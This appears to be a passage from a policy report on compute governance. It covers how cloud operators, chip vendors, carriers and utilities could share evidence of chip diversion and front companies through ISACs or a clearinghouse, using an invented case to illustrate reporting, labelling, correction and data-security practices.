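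Contracts can also solve many of the problems above by having customers agree to disclosure in advance. A clause could let the operator report the customer's name, ultimate owner and total chip-hours to a named body if specific warning signs appear. Such consent would satisfy the Stored Communications Act and many state rules on meter data. It would not resolve antitrust questions, and a company cannot consent under the GDPR on behalf of its employees. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggests contract terms as a fallback for Gold Eagle if the 2015 Act expires or its coverage is uncertain. For compute governance, contract terms would be the main legal basis, because most of the evidence falls outside the Act.

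### Four records and three recipients

Most of these laws count an ISAC as a private body, so a cloud operator can send it records that the operator could not volunteer to an agency. But if an agency directs the ISAC to collect the records, a court may treat the ISAC as the agency's agent. If the ISAC circulates customers' names among rival members, the antitrust risk is the same as if those members had exchanged the names directly.

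The table covers US law as of 4 December 2026. The last column gives settled points, and the three columns before it are interpretations that a company should check with its own lawyers.

| Record | To a rival | To an ISAC | To a US agency | Settled point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Share the serial number of a missing chip, but not a map of a customer's whole fleet | Share missing serial numbers if the contract allows it | Share with the customer's consent, or if an export licence requires it | No US law yet requires vendors to verify the location of every advanced chip they export |
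| Customer identity | Do not exchange lists; ask about one flagged customer through an intermediary | Share a flagged name if the contract allows it, and keep it from rival members | A cloud operator needs consent, a legal demand or another exception; a chip vendor mainly needs to check its contract | The 2015 Act does not permit rivals to exchange customer lists |
| Traffic summary | Share the times and addresses of an attack | Share attack data after removing unrelated personal information | Send attack data through Homeland Security's system; for other traffic, get consent or a legal demand | The 2015 Act covers information necessary to identify an attack |
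| Meter reading | Do not share | With the customer's consent, say only whether the site draws more than a set amount | Get the customer's consent or wait for a legal demand | No single federal law governs all utilities' customer data |

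## Choosing the body that receives reports

An ISAC can lawfully receive some records that a cloud operator could not volunteer to BIS, but no ISAC appears to collect evidence about compute from all four industries. Seven existing or proposed bodies could do part of this work. The table shows their status in early December 2026, and its last column lists anything that stops a report from reaching officials who can punish the company that sent it.

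| Body | Members | Subject | Funding | Government access | Separation from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Undecided; AI companies likely | Security threats involving AI | Undecided | Homeland Security is to set it up | Undecided |
| IT-ISAC (operating) | Technology companies | Cyber threats, including those that use AI | Members' dues | Exchanges intelligence with agencies | Private body with no power to punish |
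| Frontier Model Forum agreement (signed in 2025) | Large AI developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous abilities in frontier models | Member companies | Members share with one another | Private body with no power to punish |
| Gold Eagle (operating) | AI developers and infrastructure companies that volunteer | Software flaws | Federal government | Agencies run it | No published guarantee at its launch |
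| C2 ISAC (operating) | Eight communications companies | Attacks on communications networks | Non-profit backed by its founders | Builds on work with CISA | Private body with no power to punish |
| E-ISAC (operating) | Utilities and grid operators | Cyber and physical threats to the grid | Charges that NERC collects | Exchanges intelligence with agencies | Part of NERC, behind an internal barrier |
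| AI threat fusion center (proposed) | AI developers and intelligence agencies | Classified threats from the misuse of AI | Shared by companies and government | Agencies would help run it | Firewall against punitive use |

### Members

Utilities belong to the E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing center, and eight large carriers founded the C2 ISAC. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* lists them as AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. Lumen and Zayo lease out long-distance fibre, so they may hold the contracts for the fibre that would link two distant clusters. None of the eight is mainly an internet exchange, and no exchange is among the known members of the other bodies.

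Three of the largest cloud operators, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers set up in 2023. The other members when they signed the sharing agreement in March 2025 were Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so the forum had no neocloud members. Little public evidence shows how much the members use the agreement. Some of them were late to disclose the agent incidents of 2026 publicly, but they may have told one another privately.

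Chip vendors are the hardest to match with a reporting body. Intel helped found the IT-ISAC in 2001, long before accelerator smuggling was a concern. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has ties to Nvidia, plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange for intelligence on threats from AI agents. The exchange might help with the newest of the five threats, but diversion is outside its subject.

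A clearinghouse would therefore have to go through at least three bodies to get a cloud operator, a carrier and a utility to check the same site. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure has members from all four industries, but Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* describes it as a forum for finding shared weaknesses and issuing guidance. The Alliance could more easily introduce companies to one another than investigate a customer.

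Congress or the White House could also make AI a sector of its own, alongside the 16 that the US government already treats as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed this in August 2026. Its proposed sector would include chips and data centres, and CISA would lead it. The designation brings free security services and threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead. He says the new ANCHOR-CI framework offers a quicker route because it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could use that power to bring in a chip vendor or a neocloud without waiting for a new sector.

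### Subjects

The AI-ISAC has the broadest scope of the planned or existing bodies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to work with two other offices to create it, so that companies in every critical sector could share information about AI security threats. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. That would suit compute governance, where the evidence comes from several industries.

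In February 2026 the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo with several options and no timetable, and it appears not to have opened by early December. Nextgov reported that Nick Andersen of CISA said the government most needed to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. According to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*, he also wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's own efforts. Who would run the AI-ISAC was still under discussion, and a company would need to know that before deciding whether to share reports with it.

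The IT-ISAC sees no need for a new center. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that other tools such as phishing and customised malware have no ISACs of their own. It already runs forums on AI threats, exchanges reports with other ISACs through a national council and has trusted channels to government, which officials could use today to share intelligence on AI threats. The IT-ISAC has a stake in the decision, because a new center might compete with it for members. Still, its argument is sound for attacks on computers, though much weaker for diverted chips and undeclared training runs, which fall outside the cyber threats that ISACs were set up to track.

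Gold Eagle is narrower still, covering only software flaws. Reports that meet the standard for disclosure open a case in VINCE, a platform CISA already used to coordinate fixes, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This process would fit a flaw that let smugglers extract a chip's private key well, but it would not apply to a missing chip.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, is a better model for compute governance than Gold Eagle. It is a federally funded research and development center, which works for the government but is not part of it. Such a center must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so a neocloud could show it a customer list with less worry than it would show Nvidia. One drawback, as the law firm K&L Gates points out in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*,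 is that the center must fully disclose its affairs to the agency that sponsors it. The institute's sponsor is the Department of War, and companies would want a written limit on what it may see.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center for information too secret to share through an ISAC. Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI who once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants AI developers and intelligence agencies to exchange classified reports on who is trying to misuse AI and how. The center would start with biological threats. Few company employees have security clearances, so the center would also write versions of its reports without the most sensitive details.

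That classified channel could be valuable for compute governance. If an intelligence agency knew that a trading company in Singapore was a front, it could warn a cleared employee at the cloud operator without revealing the source. The information companies send back would be less useful, because Hersman would have them leave out identifiable user logs and proprietary data. This protects customers, but nobody can match Harbour Nine's cloud account to its landlord's meter without an identifier. The proposal also concerns AI developers and gives no role to chip vendors, carriers or utilities.

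### The E-ISAC's place inside NERC

The E-ISAC offers the best evidence on whether companies will report to an organisation that can also punish them. It belongs to NERC, which can seek fines of more than $1 million per violation per day when a utility breaks its reliability standards. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million over 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. A utility that tells the E-ISAC about a break-in therefore has good reason to worry that the report will reach NERC's enforcement staff.

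NERC tries to remove that worry with a written policy that bars E-ISAC staff from telling enforcement staff about possible violations they learn of from members. The policy covers enforcement staff at NERC and at the regional bodies that do most of the auditing. E-ISAC and enforcement staff also work in separate offices with separate computer systems, and a committee of senior people from the industry helps guide the E-ISAC's work.

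Even with the barrier, NERC can still fine a utility if auditors find the same violation in the utility's own files. The policy also comes from NERC's board, which oversees both groups of staff, and no statute requires it. A future board could weaken it, although the E-ISAC would probably lose a good deal of trust as a result.

Utilities have accepted, with reservations, having the E-ISAC inside NERC. In the early 2010s, some were reluctant to share information with the center because of NERC's enforcement role. A council of utility chief executives reviewed the arrangement in 2015 and asked for stronger separation and more influence for members, but it left the center inside NERC. One argument for keeping it there is that NERC funds the center from charges that electricity customers ultimately bear, so the center does not have to persuade each utility to keep paying dues.

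Continued participation is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because some reports to the E-ISAC are compulsory. The original reporting rule covered only cyber incidents that had compromised or disrupted work essential to the grid's reliability. Utilities reported none for 2016, though federal specialists responded to 59 cyber incidents that year in the wider energy sector, including oil and gas. FERC ordered a broader rule in 2018, and since 2021 utilities have also had to report certain attempted attacks to the E-ISAC and to Homeland Security. A duty to report whatever "disrupts" a system or counts as "diversion" can likewise result in no reports if it defines those terms too narrowly.

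Auditors can check this duty without opening the E-ISAC's files, by asking the utility for proof that it sent the report. A compute clearinghouse could divide the work the same way, with its own analysts reading the reports and a separate regulator checking only that companies had sent the ones the law requires.

NERC's plan to register data centres will test the barrier again. A registered data centre might hesitate to tell the E-ISAC about unusual behaviour on its site because NERC would also be its new regulator, and data-centre companies lack the utilities' long experience with the arrangement. If NERC wants them to speak freely, it would be wise to explain the policy before it first fines one of them.

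### Promising protection or compelling reports

A body can promise not to use a report against the sender, or it can require reports and punish companies that don't file them. One office would find it hard to do both, because companies that expect to be fined for what they report will disclose as little as the rule allows.

In aviation, one agency receives confidential safety reports and another enforces the rules. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes the names before it passes on any lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, has agreed not to use these reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

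Compute governance could not copy this promise unchanged, because many of its reports would be about crimes, usually committed by someone other than the sender. The protection should therefore cover the sender but not the subject of the report. Suppose a neocloud discovers that a customer renting 8,000 H100s belongs to a group in Shenzhen. The rental is far above the BIS limit, so the neocloud may have broken the rule by operating without a licence. The receiving body could tell BIS about the customer, and BIS could agree not to use the report as evidence against the neocloud, unless the neocloud had known about the Shenzhen group all along.

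Hersman's firewall is broader and would keep shared data out of any punitive regulatory or law-enforcement action. Developers may need that assurance before they discuss biological threats with intelligence agencies, but the same rule would prevent the body from helping BIS prosecute a smuggler.

BIS already makes a limited version of the narrower promise. It reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, and since 2023 it has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a heavier penalty. This gives companies with a serious violation a reason to come forward, but few will take an early suspicion to the enforcement agency itself before their lawyers have finished investigating.

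The White House's AI task force is considering both approaches. In November 2026, according to CNA, its members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways for infrastructure companies to report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They do not appear to have discussed smuggled chips or front companies.

### Why companies hold back

Everyone who receives a report can benefit from it, but the sender bears most of the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty cloud operators belong to a clearinghouse. A report costs its sender $50,000 in staff and legal time, and each member, including the sender, gains $10,000 from it. The group gains $200,000, but the sender is $40,000 worse off. An operator that considers only its own finances will read the others' reports and send none, which is known as free-riding. If all twenty do this,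 there are no reports to read, and each operator is $150,000 worse off than if every member had sent one.

Free-riding is likely to be worse in compute governance than in cybersecurity. A bank that shares details of an attack can hope that another bank's warning will later protect its own network, whereas a cloud operator that learns of a front company mostly gains a reason to turn away a paying customer, and the benefit goes to the public.

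A clearinghouse can reduce the sender's cost by accepting rough reports and having its own staff check them and remove identifying details. In the example, it would have to bring that cost below $10,000. It could also refuse to serve members that never contribute, as some sharing groups do, but the front company might approach one of the excluded operators next.

Reporting also carries legal risk. A customer may sue over a mistaken report, and a correct one may reveal that the sender broke a rule. Legal protection for sharing covers the risk of a customer lawsuit well only when the report concerns a cyberattack. For other reports, a large company with its own lawyers can judge the risk more easily than a small neocloud, which may decide not to report.

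The commercial risk of reporting differs between the four industries. A utility usually has a local monopoly, so it has little to fear from rivals, although a developer might build its next data centre in another utility's territory. A chip vendor may lose a reseller and have to admit that its own checks failed. A cloud operator could lose the most, because the customer can move to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

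Operators will also care who reads their reports. The C2 ISAC's first board consists of the eight founders' security chiefs, which is reasonable for a group that shares details of attacks on its members. If cloud operators built a clearinghouse the same way, a board of rivals might read their reports about customers. Independent staff should handle those reports, and the board should see only totals.

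### The government's automated system

The most detailed public figures on contribution are for CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service, which companies and agencies have used since 2016 to exchange machine-readable indicators of cyber threats. Membership is voluntary and free. The table combines annual figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the DHS Office of Inspector General.

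| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The inspector general had already reported in September 2024 that sharing fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022 and that participation reached its lowest level since 2017. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. According to The Record, the volume of sharing fell mainly because a key federal agency, which alone had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns.

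The yearly figures support this explanation. From 2020 to 2021 the service lost half its participants, but volume fell by only 18 per cent. The next year it lost another tenth of its participants and 92 per cent of its volume. Most participants had been contributing very little, so volume depended far more on which ones left than on how many.

The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year. It passed on data from its own customers and added more than 4 million indicators to each of the service's two main collections, which made up 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. All other participants together supplied less than about 2.3 million.

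The number of indicators shared is also a poor measure of their value. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA made only limited progress on the overall quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while participation was still growing. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those interviewed called the service useful, but satisfied members may well have been more likely to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month. If it cost the same in earlier years, each indicator cost roughly $15 in 2022 and just over $1 in 2024, though the cheaper indicators were not necessarily useful.

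CISA agreed to review by June 2026 whether the service was worth keeping. It said it had no near-term plan to close the service, and it is developing a wider exchange that would absorb it. CISA has also become a less certain partner. An industry source told Axios that staff cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Geller reports that public discussion of the White House's AI task force has left the agency out, and that experts think this could hamper its work with infrastructure companies (*As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026).

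A compute clearinghouse would face the same dependence on one or two contributors. Nvidia supplies so many of the world's accelerators that its departure could remove most of the chip records at once. The clearinghouse should secure long-term commitments from its few essential members before it recruits hundreds of minor ones. It should also publish how many reports led to a confirmed finding, because the number of reports alone would have made 2024 look like a very successful year for CISA.

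### Voluntary, contractual and compulsory membership

The research organisation RAND describes four ways to make AI developers follow security standards, which also apply fairly well to reporting. The government could enforce standards for high-risk developers, or it could approve companies that want to sell AI to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies that comply. Or companies could regulate themselves, with more help and intelligence from the government. Each option relies less on law than the one before it and more on the companies' own willingness.

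Voluntary membership is the quickest to arrange, and it works best when members need one another's warnings. Cloud operators need warnings about stolen model weights and attacks by AI agents because any of them could be the next target. They have much less need for warnings about front companies. An operator that profits from asking customers few questions has no reason to join, and an honest member can leave whenever its lawyers have concerns.

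Making membership of a clearinghouse a condition of business would bring in some companies that would not join voluntarily. Nvidia could add membership to the conditions it sets for neoclouds, and federal agencies could require it of companies that sell them computing. Lenders that finance data centres could also require it, since a borrower may struggle to repay if its main tenant turns out to be barred from renting chips. These contracts can bind companies abroad without a new treaty or statute.

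A contract has to require reports as well as membership, or a company can join and send nothing. The vendor or lender also has to be willing to enforce it. A vendor may hesitate to cut off a neocloud that buys thousands of chips a year, and a lender may not want to push a borrower into default. Companies that buy second-hand chips, or pay for their data centres in cash, would escape these requirements.

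A legal duty covers everyone within reach of the law and stops customers from shopping around for the least curious operator. It could also settle whether a cloud operator may give a customer's details to BIS, which US communications law now restricts. But it has to make silence more expensive than reporting. Take the customer that rents 8,000 chips for 90 days at a price of about $35 million, and suppose that the operator would lose $10 million in profit by reporting it. If the chance that anyone discovers the operator's silence is one in ten, then:

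- penalty needed = $10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million

The US export-control statute limits most civil fines to twice the value of the transaction. If the rental counted as the transaction, BIS could impose a fine of at most $70 million. That would be enough to deter a neocloud only if the chance of discovery were above one in seven (10 ÷ 70). BIS can also deny a company access to US exports, which a neocloud would fear more than the fine. Neither penalty applies until Congress or BIS makes it an offence not to report.

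Harsh penalties can lead companies to report too much. US banks and other financial businesses, including casinos and money transmitters, must report suspicious activity, and the law protects them from lawsuits when they do. They can face heavy fines for missing something, so they report often, filing about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. A survey of large banks, published by their trade group in 2018, found that law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of reports. Cloud operators have far fewer customers than banks, but a vague duty to report anything suspicious could still overwhelm a receiving body with a small staff.

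The duty to report should therefore cover a few facts that a company can establish without guessing at motives, such as a chip that has missed its location checks for a set time, a customer above the BIS limit that will not name its owner, or total chip-hours above a threshold. Companies could report these facts to BIS. An independent non-profit could take vaguer suspicions from all four industries under a promise that protects the sender, while the ISACs continued to handle cyberattacks. No such non-profit appears to exist yet. It could have the same legal form as the institute behind VINCE and be separated from enforcement as the E-ISAC is. If Congress agreed, a compulsory charge on accelerator sales could fund it.

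## Handling a sensitive report

A non-profit clearinghouse for all four industries would soon hold accusations against named companies, and some of those accusations would be false. The routine proposed below is based mainly on how existing clearinghouses handle cyber threats.

The report concerns Harbour Nine, the invented firm with a cluster in Malaysia. It also rents 8,000 H100s through its Singaporean parent from a cloud operator in Thailand, supposedly to adapt small models for shipping firms. Forty days into the rental, the operator notices that a single job has kept all the chips busy almost from the start. It also finds that the Hong Kong company paying the bills belongs to a group in Shenzhen and does not appear in Harbour Nine's ownership file. If the Shenzhen group secretly controls Harbour Nine, the rental is far above the BIS limit.

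### What the report contains

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) contains the closest official template, a checklist for reporting attacks on AI systems. The checklist omits much of what an investigator would need to know about Harbour Nine.

| Field | Harbour Nine report | In CISA's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The operator's own bills and usage records | Yes |
| Customer and declared owner | Registration numbers of Harbour Nine's parent and its listed shareholder | Only the attacker's identity, if known |
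| Payer | Registration number of the Hong Kong company | No |
| Chip model and count | 8,000 H100s | Hardware configuration, but no count |
| Amount of use | 7.7 million chip-hours in 40 days | No |
| Claimed site | The operator's data centre in Thailand | No |
| Claimed and observed use | Small models for shipping firms; one job on all the chips | No |
| Confidence, out of 100 | Payer belongs to the Shenzhen group: 90. The group controls Harbour Nine: 40 | Yes, in words such as "confirmed" or "speculative" |

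A compute report needs a separate confidence figure for each claim. An operator may be nearly sure who pays the bills but only guessing who controls the compute, and a single score of 65 would hide that difference.

### From submission to release

The operator first has to decide when to report and whether to give its name. E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) encourages utilities to report early, even with incomplete details, and lets them post with or without attribution. Here the operator should give its name to the staff, who withhold it from other members. CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness* describes the same rule for the agency's automated service. If reports were entirely anonymous, the staff could not ask follow-up questions and a rival could invent an accusation. The operator also has to avoid alerting Harbour Nine, but it can safely ask who the Hong Kong company is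 if it asks every customer about unfamiliar payers.

Before sending the report, the operator removes employees' names, login records and customer files, because tracing an owner doesn't require them. US law requires a similar step for cyber threat reports. The DOE Office of Inspector General judged the department's rules for this step sufficient in *The Department of Energy's Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023). Officials said they knew of no violations, but that is weak evidence that the rules work in practice.

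Removing too much is also a mistake, because the staff need the registration numbers for matching. They should keep a full version and write a shorter one for release. Readers could still identify the operator if the released version left out its name but mentioned 8,000 H100s in Thailand, since few companies there could rent out that many. "More than 5,000 chips in Southeast Asia" would hide the operator better.

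The staff then check who sent the report and whether its claims are true. In 2022 an impostor joined InfraGard, the FBI's network for sharing threat information with industry, by applying in the name of a real chief executive, and collected the contact details of more than 80,000 members. The staff should therefore call the operator on a number they already have, not one in the message. A genuine sender can still be mistaken, so the staff also ask for an invoice and look up the companies in official registers.

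Next, the staff search earlier reports for the same companies. They can also use private set intersection to search customer lists that operators have not handed over. Suppose a second operator has reported a customer whose bills the Hong Kong company pays. That report is new evidence if the operator found the payments in its own records. But if its security chief only heard about the company from the Thai operator, the staff would be counting one suspicion twice by treating the report as new evidence.

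The alert should go only to companies that can check something, such as the second operator. Sending it to every member would make Harbour Nine more likely to hear of it and give members more alerts to read. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026) reports that department officials complained of "information-sharing fatigue" from the quantity of cyber threat indicators, although the evaluators found no effect on sharing.

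An earlier fall in numbers shows how hard it is to judge whether alerts have become more selective. The department received 428,391 indicators and defensive measures from Homeland Security in 2021 and 46,670 in 2022. An official told the DOE Office of Inspector General that Homeland Security had become better at choosing what to send. But the whole automated service shrank by a similar proportion that year, mainly because one large supplier left, and that may explain the drop better.

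When the staff release the alert, they should state that the Hong Kong company pays the bills of a customer that does not list it as an owner, and ask recipients whether it also pays for any of their customers and who owns those customers. They should not call Harbour Nine a Chinese front company, because the operator's confidence in that claim is only 40 out of 100.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

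The staff also have to specify how widely recipients may share the alert. Security teams usually do this with the labels in the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of cyber incident response teams. CISA adopted version 2.0 in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. The protocol has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

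| Label | Who may see the information | Effect on the Harbour Nine alert |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it from the source | A security chief could not ask the billing team to look up the payer |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The billing team could search its records |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Some of the operator's customers might hear of it |
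| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Suitable for describing the method without naming anyone |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Suitable for annual statistics |

TLP:AMBER+STRICT fits best. Under plain TLP:AMBER, an employee might think it acceptable to mention the alert to customers, because FIRST defines a client as anyone who receives cybersecurity services from the organisation. That could include a cloud operator's customers, and therefore Harbour Nine itself. Even the strict label might allow the alert to reach every member of an information-sharing body, because FIRST's definition of "organization" can be that broad. The staff should add a line that limits the alert to employees of the named recipient.

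Anyone who wants to share the alert more widely must ask the source for explicit permission. The staff should therefore agree with the Thai operator in advance whether BIS may see it. The labels restrict only who sees the information. They do not override freedom of information laws or set encryption rules. They also would not stop the second operator from using the alert to win Harbour Nine's business, so a membership contract would have to forbid that.

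### STIX and TAXII

Once a body handles many reports, members will want their software to read the reports. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for threat reports, and TAXII is a standard way to deliver them. A TAXII server keeps collections of STIX files, and a member's software logs in and requests whatever is new. E-ISAC and CISA both run such feeds.

The STIX 2.1 standard, maintained by OASIS, lets software exchange information including attack indicators, locations, confidence levels and data markings such as TLP labels. It has separate records for a sighting, meaning that someone saw something, and an opinion, meaning whether someone agrees with another party's information. Keeping these separate would help the staff avoid counting the same suspicion twice.

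The list has no record type for accelerators, clusters or rentals. Users can add their own fields as extensions, so a compute body could define fields for chip model, chip count, claimed site and payer once for all its members. It would need to check that members fill them in consistently. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, Energy Department officials complained that an intelligence feed they used had inconsistent or inaccurate tags.

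FIRST designed the TLP labels mainly for people to read and leaves their use in automated exchange to whoever builds the system. Serial numbers of missing chips can go in an automatic feed, because a computer can match them exactly. An accusation against a company should go to a named person, because otherwise a member's software might suspend the company's account before anyone has read the alert.

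### Correction and deletion

Suppose the Thai operator learns three weeks later that the Hong Kong company is a leasing firm that finances rentals for dozens of unrelated customers. This explains the payments to both operators, so the staff have to withdraw the alert. STIX files have a field that shows whether the author has revoked the object, according to MITRE's *MarkingDefinition*. But revoking a file does not erase the copies in members' emails and spreadsheets.

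The staff therefore need a list of everyone who received the alert, and each recipient should confirm that it has corrected its records. If the staff deleted their own copy, they would no longer know who needed the correction, and Harbour Nine might have trouble renting chips for years without learning why. The staff should keep a short note that they investigated the payment and found an innocent explanation, so that the next operator to notice it does not reopen the case.

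If nobody has confirmed or disproved a report, deleting it after 90 days would limit the damage from a breach. But a developer who trains for 90 days at each of four operators in turn would then have its record erased at every move. A compromise is to delete the full report after 90 days and keep only the chip-hours and a coded form of the owner's registration number for two years. The code should depend on a secret key held by an outside trustee, because a thief could easily recover the number from a plain hash.

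### A precedent among power utilities

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) already handles sensitive evidence from companies on a large scale. It lets utilities benefit from classified information that most of their staff are not allowed to see:

1. A utility installs sensors on its office computer network, which send traffic data to the programme.
2. Analysts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the Department of Energy, examine the data with both unclassified and classified tools.
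3. E-ISAC, which manages the programme, receives the results and warns the utilities affected.
4. E-ISAC removes details that identify a utility and shares the findings with its other members, including those without sensors.

According to an early DOE account, more than 26 utilities took part, together serving 75 per cent of US electricity customers. By December 2025 the share was over 90 per cent, according to *Testimony of Michael Ball*, by E-ISAC's chief executive (Ball, 2025). Rented compute is also concentrated in a few companies, so a similar programme could cover most of it with a few dozen members. But a front company can rent from an operator outside the programme, whereas a hacker targeting a particular utility cannot avoid that utility's sensors.

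Participants pay a fee, but E-ISAC's guide does not give the amount. E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* reported that the Energy Department was working on a cheaper version, though department and NERC officials would not discuss cost barriers with the news outlet. A separate federal scheme, which has received about $3 million a year in the past, has helped smaller utilities join since 2018. Small neoclouds would probably need similar help.

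The best evidence that CRISP works comes from E-ISAC itself. Ball says E-ISAC began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA warned the public. That lead was useful, but the group had been active since mid-2021. The programme shared over 1,100 threat indicators with companies in 2019 and 2020. That is about three every two days, few enough for people to read. The DOE Office of Inspector General tested whether the department followed the information-sharing law, not whether its sharing was effective, so these figures do not show how many attacks the programme stopped.

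It is also unclear how much classified information reaches the utilities. Officials told the inspector general that the department shared no classified threat information with company representatives in 2021 or 2022, although those representatives held 67 active security clearances by 2022. In 2025 Ball said participants received both classified and unclassified information. The practice may have changed, or the officials and Ball may mean different things by "sharing".

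For compute, operators could send the registration numbers of their very large customers to a national laboratory, which would compare them with a secret list of front companies. The laboratory would tell the operator only that it should check a particular account. But a dishonest operator could submit its own front companies to find out which ones the government had not yet identified. Audits and search limits, which private set intersection also needs, would help prevent this. Cloud operators may also object to sensors because their traffic data is about their customers. Utilities' traffic data is mostly about their own staff, yet CRISP still worried some of them, according to a critic quoted in E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise*.

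### Dangers of the central store

A store of compute reports would show where large clusters are, which would help saboteurs and thieves looking for chips or model weights. In January 2024, intruders broke into a comparable store, CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held security plans and vulnerability assessments for hazardous chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken data, but warned plants that the intruders might have had access to it. The law behind the programme had expired six months earlier, so deleting the data sooner could have removed much of the risk. A compute body could also keep sites and company names in separate stores, linked only by case numbers, so that a thief would need to break into both.

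Rivals could use the customer lists to approach one another's largest clients, so members should not be able to browse the store, and the body should log every search its staff make. Permissions can also fail, as they did in 2023, when a wrong setting on a Homeland Security platform exposed restricted intelligence to thousands of unauthorized people. An internal inquiry later counted about 1,500 improper views, more than 500 of them by people in the private sector. The system's logs made that count possible, but the error had lasted about two months, so someone outside the analysis team should review the logs every week.

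A member may also be the subject of a report. If the second operator secretly belonged to the Shenzhen group, the alert would warn the people under investigation. The staff should check who owns each recipient before releasing an alert, and nobody on loan from a member should work on a case about that member. If every member normally received every alert, a member could infer from a missing case number that it had been excluded, so each member should see only the alerts addressed to it.

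Foreign members pose a different problem because their governments may be able to demand what they receive. Microsoft has faced this in a programme that gives security companies early details of software flaws. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member for leaking confidential material. In 2025 it stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. A compute body could likewise base its limits on a member's legal duties instead of its nationality. It cannot exclude all foreign companies, because much of the evidence about diversion is in Malaysia and Singapore. Foreign companies could answer narrow questions without receiving other members' reports. They may also worry about reports stored in the United States, where a court can order the body to hand over its files.

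Even an honest member may have intruders on its network. Ball says that Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, compromised nine US telecommunications companies in late 2024, and cites a report that named Comcast and the data-centre company Digital Realty as victims. If a carrier downloads an alert about a Chinese front company, such a group might read it before the carrier's staff do. For the most sensitive cases, members should read alerts on the body's own system, so that fewer copies are stored on their networks. An intruder who controls an employee's computer could still see the screen.

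A compute body can lose members over concerns about its security, even without a proven theft. Security concerns about CISA itself hurt its automated sharing service, according to The Washington Times (2024). A compute body should therefore pay for independent tests of its systems before it accepts its first report, and tell members promptly when a test or an intruder finds a weakness.

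## Acting on an alert

A company that receives an alert about a customer like Harbour Nine has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether the suspicion is right. The possible responses range from phoning the customer to cutting the electricity to the whole building. No law or industry agreement ranks these responses for compute governance, so the order below is a proposal.

### Seven controls, from mild to severe

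| Control | Speed | Can it be undone? | Harm to bystanders | Legal authority | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | Hours to days | Yes, but it may warn a guilty customer | None | None needed | Any supplier |
| Inspect the site or records | Days to weeks | Yes | Little, if inspectors protect other tenants' data | Contract, export licence or warrant | Vendor, BIS or a court |
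| Refuse new supply | Immediate for new orders | Yes, after a delay | The buyer's honest clients wait longer | A seller's freedom to choose customers, or an export ban | Vendor or BIS |
| Limit or suspend an account | Minutes | Yes, but not the lost time | The customer's own users lose service | Cloud contract or government order | Cloud operator |
| Block traffic | Minutes | Yes | Anyone who shares the blocked address or line | Network contract, network protection or court order | Network operator |
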